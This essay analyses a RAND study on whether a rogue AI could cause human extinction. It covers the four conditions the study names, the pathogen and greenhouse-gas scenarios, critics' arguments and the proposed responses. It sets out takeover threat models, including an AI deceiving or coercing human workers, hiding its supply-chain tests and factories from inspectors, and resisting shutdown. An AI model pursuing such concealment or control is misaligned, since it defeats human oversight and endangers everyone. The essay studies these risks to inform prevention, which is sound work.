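4. Chip factories and their suppliers have stopped as well, so no replacements arrive.
5. The AI stops working while people in isolated places are still alive.

The report reaches the same conclusion in its discussion of pathogens. Once enough people had died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, also argues that an AI would destroy the system that keeps it running if it killed the people who sustain the grid and make its chips.

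By this argument, the attack succeeds only if the AI's equipment keeps working after the last maintainer has gone for at least as long as the AI needs to find and kill the last survivors. Neither the report's wording nor Vermeer's specifies how long the equipment must last, although this makes a great difference. An AI with solar panels, a warehouse of spare parts and a few good repair robots might last for several years without making any chips. That might be long enough to reach a few known settlements, but probably not to search every forest and island.

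### What self-sufficiency would require

To last indefinitely, an AI would need machines to do all the work that people now do to maintain it. It would need a steady supply of electricity, and robots to repair power lines, pumps and computers. Those robots would wear out, so it would also need mines, refineries and factories to make new robots and chips, and more machines to maintain the factories. If any essential part were missing, the system would eventually stop working.

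Dexterous robots would not be enough. AI Impacts points out that most humans have capable hands but lack the specialised skills these industries depend on. Much of that expertise is confined to particular organisations, and others have struggled to copy it. A cautious AI would therefore test its entire supply chain before it killed anyone, because otherwise its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. Such a test would be very hard to hide, because it would mean running mines, power stations and chip factories without workers while people were still alive to notice.

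The only published estimate of how long AI systems would need to become completely self-sufficient comes from Yamakawa (2024), which concluded that it could take more than a century with the technology of the time, but that human help could speed this up considerably. Part of the analysis relied on a language model's answers, and AI has advanced quickly since, so the figure of a century is dated and unreliable. The finding about human help is more informative, because an AI that worked openly with willing people could become self-sufficient much sooner than one that had to work in secret.

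More recent evidence covers individual abilities rather than a complete system. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Both abilities matter for running a power station. Models have improved since then, but the machines an AI would need to survive without people would still have to be built. Self-sufficiency therefore looks like the condition that current AI is furthest from meeting.

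### An AI that keeps some people working

An AI might avoid the deadline by keeping its maintainers alive at first. If it took control of a country or the world, it could keep enough people working to run the grid, mines and factories while it built machines to replace them. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The AI could test each part of its supply chain while people were still available to correct mistakes, which would remove much of the risk that AI Impacts describes.

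In this case the AI could take control before it was self-sufficient, but it would still have to meet the fourth condition by the time it killed the last workers.

An AI could do without machines to replace its human maintainers if it killed them last. It would then have to outlast them only briefly, and breaking down afterwards would not reverse the extinction. This would be enough for an AI whose only objective was extinction, but one that wanted humans out of the way for some further purpose would have to keep operating to achieve it. Whether an AI needs to be self-sufficient therefore depends partly on why it wants people dead.

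Both versions make the third condition harder to meet. The AI would have to deceive or coerce a large workforce for years, and those workers could sabotage the machinery once they understood what was coming. The plan also rests on the very large assumption that the AI has already won control.

### Gases that outlast the AI

The second test is a release of long-lived greenhouse gases. Human workers could run the factories and power stations until the release, so the AI would not need to be self-sufficient. The gases would then keep heating the planet even if every computer failed. Vermeer's reason for the fourth condition is that an AI must take follow-up action against survivors, but this does not apply if no habitable place remains.

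The report's own analysis also suggests this. Its requirements for geoengineering, as The Sociable lists them, leave out self-sufficiency, although the report's general list includes it for all three scenarios.

An AI might still need to survive for two reasons. First, if it released the gas gradually, the early warming could alarm governments or disrupt the workforce before there was enough gas in the air, and the AI would then have to finish production without human help. Second, the planet would take time to heat. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish completed extinction from an earlier stage in which people are still alive but can no longer sustain the species. Before that stage, people with working industry might try to remove the gas, cool the planet by other means, or build shelters that could support them indefinitely. The AI could obstruct those efforts only if it were still running.

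The AI therefore doesn't need to be self-sufficient in the simplest version of this scenario, where it releases enough gas at once and nobody can reverse the effect. It needs to be self-sufficient only if it has to finish the release after its workforce is gone, or stop survivors from reversing the effect.

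## Whether all four conditions are needed, and what the report recommends

In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that the team concluded an AI's "extinction project would fail" if it lacked any of the four conditions. He makes no exception for a scenario in which the gas outlasts the AI. The study's practical value depends on this central claim, because a government that could block one indispensable condition would not have to block the other three.

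### Necessary, sufficient and unlikely

A necessary condition is something without which an outcome cannot happen. Let *E* stand for extinction caused by an AI, and let *O*, *C*, *P* and *S* stand for the objective, control of physical systems, persuasion and concealment, and self-sufficiency. Vermeer's claim is then:

*E* ⇒ (*O* and *C* and *P* and *S*)

If all four conditions are necessary, removing any one of them would prevent an AI from causing human extinction. But an AI that met all four could still fail, for example if inspectors found its factories or an island closed its harbour in time. The list may also be incomplete. Axios reports that AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods and at resisting attempts to shut it down, and neither ability is on RAND's list.

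Extinction could still be likely even if it requires all four conditions. Its chance cannot be higher than that of the least likely condition, but it could be close to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition had a 10 percent chance of being met this century. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them being met would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If a single advance in AI brought all four at once, it would be 1 in 10. An AI that could run a complicated industry would probably also be good at hiding its work and at managing without people, so meeting one of these three conditions probably makes the others more likely. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the fourth condition, the objective of causing extinction, because a more capable system is not automatically more hostile.

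Vermeer concedes that someone might build an AI that meets all four conditions. He points out that developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems and have observed AI capable of scheming and deception.

### A requirement of every scenario or a summary

The report's general list applies to "any of the three scenarios". The lists for single scenarios that The Sociable reproduces are shorter.

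| Condition | Pathogens | Malicious geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Objective to cause extinction | Listed | Listed |
| Control of physical systems | Listed, through human help or capable robots | Listed, as large-scale chemical manufacturing |
| Persuasion and concealment | Not listed | Concealment only |
| Self-sufficiency | Listed | Not listed |

Only the objective and some means of acting on the physical world appear in both columns. The team found no plausible route to extinction with nuclear weapons, and The Sociable gives no such list for them. So each of the four conditions seems to be needed in at least one scenario, but not in all of them, although The Sociable may have shortened the original lists.

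The condition missing from the pathogen column still applies, since an AI would have to deceive any human helpers and hide its preparations. Only the gap in the geoengineering column is a real exception, because the gases can outlast the AI.

A later paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), cites the extinction study when it describes an existentially threatening AI, but lists only three features: integration with key systems, survival without human maintainers, and goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. It leaves out persuasion and concealment, and does not require that the AI aim to kill everyone. The change makes some sense, because the paper concerns an AI that people have already discovered and that might threaten only the American government. Still, it suggests that Vermeer does not treat the original four conditions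 as a fixed test.

The claim that an AI needs all four conditions holds best for pathogens, which seem to require them all. For geoengineering, an AI needs three of them and only sometimes the other, the ability to operate without human engineers. If factories had already released the gas, a government could not count on the AI breaking down without its engineers to prevent extinction.

### Taking control first

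The Existential Risk Observatory objects to the choice of three methods because it doubts the whole approach. In its view, the RAND team was trying to predict how something far more intelligent than its members would think and act.

The Observatory also argues that an AI could take over the world without first killing everyone, and that extinction could come later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory they want, because a show of strength is usually enough. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender. At that rate, about one death for every 7,800 people, taking over today's world would kill roughly a million people, whereas extinction by the RAND definition requires more than 8 billion deaths.

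The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was. German troops had been fighting in the country for four days before the bombing, so the ratio leaves out the soldiers who had already died and the army that made the threat credible. The Dutch also had reason to expect most of them to live. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its purpose both before and after it won. But the example also understates the danger, because the occupation of the Netherlands ended when other countries fought on, and if an AI controlled the whole world, nobody outside its control would be left to fight it.

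This objection weakens Vermeer's judgement that extinction would be "very hard" more than it weakens the four conditions. The AI would still have to meet most of them, but it could do so after taking control, whereas in the attacks RAND studied it must have nearly everything in place before it begins. Anyone who waited for signs that the AI could sustain itself without humans would therefore notice the danger too late to stop it.

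The Observatory's reason for praising the study's focus on capabilities also implies that the need for an objective of causing extinction offers little protection, because many AI systems and people might supply that objective and only one would need to.

### The demand for a concrete method

In the comments on the Observatory's essay, JanJoar replied that critics of the study should start by naming an extinction strategy that would work. JanJoar accepted that nobody can reason as a superhuman entity would, but argued that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction. JanJoar also thought that losing control of an AI would not make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction.

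The Observatory answered that control makes every method easier, because a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. It cited past genocides as proof that this works even with simple technology, and added that an AI in control would have billions of years to finish.

The genocides are weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests, because they left survivors. The argument about time is much stronger. An island that closes its harbour can outlast an epidemic, but it cannot hide for centuries from a power that controls the world's ships and satellites. Such a power could also add to today's 12,000 warheads if it controlled the factories that make them.

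The main gap in the Observatory's argument comes earlier, where it lists several ways an AI might gain influence, such as manipulating the media or hiring people with stolen money, but doesn't explain how these would add up to control of every government and army. Critics don't have to name the exact method, just as a beginner can be certain of losing to a chess champion without knowing which move will decide the game. But chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI would start with no army or territory of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki devote a chapter to why intelligence alone is not enough, and treat resources and coordination as separate constraints.

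JanJoar and the RAND team don't explain why today's list of methods should still be complete when AI systems do much of the world's science. Failing to find a fourth method now is weak evidence that a better researcher wouldn't find one.

### The recommendations

The report recommends watching for risk indicators, studying the risks of AI broadly and pursuing a research agenda. In Scientific American, Vermeer also calls for fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on chemicals that heat the planet, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. The table shows which part of the analysis each recommendation relates to.

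| Recommendation | Condition or scenario |
|---|---|
| Watch for risk indicators | All four conditions |
| Study AI risks broadly | Catastrophes short of extinction, and routes outside the three scenarios |
| Pursue a research agenda | The unsettled verdicts on pathogens and on AI's part in geoengineering |
| Fund AI safety research | The objective, and concealment from developers |
| Cut nuclear arsenals | Nuclear war, and attacks that combine methods |
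| Restrict potent greenhouse gases | Malicious geoengineering |
| Improve pandemic surveillance | Pathogens |

Restricting the gases is the best targeted of these measures, since the geoengineering scenario requires years of production. Limits on production would obstruct a human attacker as well as an AI, including an AI that did not need to keep running after its human workers died. Inspectors would have to monitor factories as well as the atmosphere, because an attacker might store the gas and release it all at once.

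Pandemic surveillance matters because isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction by disease, and they can close themselves off only if a warning reaches them in time. According to Axios, a separate RAND report lists nine ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, including tighter controls and safeguards. Cutting nuclear arsenals has the weakest connection to extinction, since the team expected some people to survive even a war fought with every existing warhead. It would help prevent extinction by denying an attacker weapons to use against survivors of a pandemic. The cuts would also be worth making simply because they would make an ordinary nuclear war less deadly.

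None of these measures directly limits an AI's control of machinery or its ability to operate without people. Four months later, Vermeer and his colleagues proposed design rules for robots that would partly limit control of machinery. For self-sufficiency, the report's advice is essentially to watch for indicators. A useful one might be a power station or chip factory that runs for months without staff.

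Watching for indicators requires agreement about what to look for. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that experts disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. People can run and modify openly available models without anyone monitoring them. There is also no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, and protection for employees who report dangers, and they urge governments to consider requiring developers to report incidents. Without such measures, the advice to watch for indicators offers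 little guidance.

The Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and says the study accepts safety research mostly where it would be worthwhile for other reasons. This is not quite fair, because when Vermeer writes that such research makes sense even for people who doubt the extinction argument, he is trying to persuade sceptics, not to limit spending. But the criticism is partly right, since the programme lets developers continue without slowing down while others study the danger.

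### The argument over halting AI

Vermeer argues that the possibility of extinction does not justify stopping AI development altogether. He rejects the precautionary principle in this case, which holds that people should avoid an action that might cause grave harm even when the harm is uncertain. Shutting AI down makes sense, he writes, only if people don't care much about its benefits. They do care, and he thinks they should not give up those benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even one as serious as extinction.

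The "only if" is mistaken. A person can value the benefits of AI highly and still think they aren't worth the risk, just as a person can want a new medicine and still want it tested first. The argument also assumes that a halt would give up the benefits for good, but a temporary one would only delay them.

Whether a pause in AI development is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction and how many lives AI would otherwise save. If a pause lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8.2 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. If AI would otherwise have saved 2 million lives a year through better medicine, a pause of up to about four years would save more lives than it lost. With a risk reduction ten times smaller, that limit would fall to five months. These numbers are made up, but deciding whether to pause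 requires estimates like them, and Vermeer's team declined to estimate the probability of extinction. That was reasonable for a study of what is possible, but it gives him little basis for saying that the benefits outweigh the risk, because a "highly uncertain" risk is not necessarily very small.

A weakness of the precautionary argument is that banning every technology for which we can't rule out extinction would also ban much of biology and chemistry. A halt might also fail. Axios notes that Chinese and American companies are building powerful models, some of them free to download, so a country that stopped alone might give up the benefits and keep most of the danger. The irreversibility of extinction is still a strong reason for caution, because people can end a mistaken pause.

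*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Vermeer's. It compares several courses the world might take, including light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow one another down. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, which it calls "Off Switch and Halt". Yet one of its immediate proposals is only that the United States build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and prepare for international agreements. Vermeer's objection does not apply to that proposal, since an off switch takes away little of AI's benefit until somebody uses it.

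A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* wants an international ban. The contributor expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years, thinks human extinction or complete disempowerment may be more likely than not, and argues that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out. That last claim conflicts with the RAND study's pathogen scenario, in which resilience decides whether humanity dies out, because the species survives if enough isolated communities do.

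The calls of September 2026 were mostly about the speed of AI development. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation between laboratories and between countries to "pace" the most advanced AI, with more outside observers. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that several executives endorsed slowing down for safety reasons. Franzen was not persuaded, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

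Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not a measurement, and executives who endorse slower development still face pressure from investors to move faster. But Vermeer's case against shutting AI down is a poor answer to Hubinger and these executives. Slower development would delay some benefits but sacrifice few, and it would give researchers time to do the safety work he recommends.

### Whether humans would have time to respond

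Vermeer expects that humans would have time to respond to an extinction threat. The report's scenarios support this, since building a chemical industry or hunting down survivors would take months or years. But that time helps only if people notice the threat while they can still stop it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

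Vermeer's November 2025 paper asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He examines three drastic options in outline:

- **Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space**, which might damage the electronics an AI runs on. The effect is very uncertain, the harm to people's own infrastructure would be enormous, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
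- **A shutdown of the global internet**, which would hinder an AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies but not destroy it. The network has too many alternative routes for a complete shutdown, and society depends on it too.
- **Specialised AI tools**, which would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these relatively more promising, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control.

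Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention therefore matters most. He mentions the "shut-it-down approach" as one possible means of prevention but doesn't judge its merits. He had rejected it in Scientific American a few months earlier. He doesn't retract that rejection in the paper, but his findings make a halt look better, because a halt is more valuable when there is no good remedy for failure.

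In Robot Insurgency, RAND's tabletop exercise about a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents, participants also had to respond without knowing who the attacker was. Smith and colleagues report that in all four runs, the participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. They wanted to deter further aggression if it was China, but to get China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. They saw these responses as incompatible, and the script did not identify the attacker until a week had passed. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, because the AI agents had spread so widely. They thought some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also wanted backup systems, secure communications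 and a private channel to China in place before any crisis.

Neither work directly tests the report's expectation that people would have time to respond. The exercise's designers decided how far the AI would spread, and the November paper assumes an AI that is already worldwide. The paper also sets aside local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Local measures would matter most against malicious geoengineering, because the authorities could close a chemical plant without finding every copy of the AI. The report's expectation remains fairly plausible for an attack that depends on large, visible factories.

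It is much weaker if the AI takes control first. People could then act only between recognising the danger and losing the ability to respond, and that period could be very short even if extinction were decades away. According to Franzen, Amodei wrote in his essay that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This forecast may be wrong, but if it came true, governments would face the situation for which Vermeer found no reliable response.
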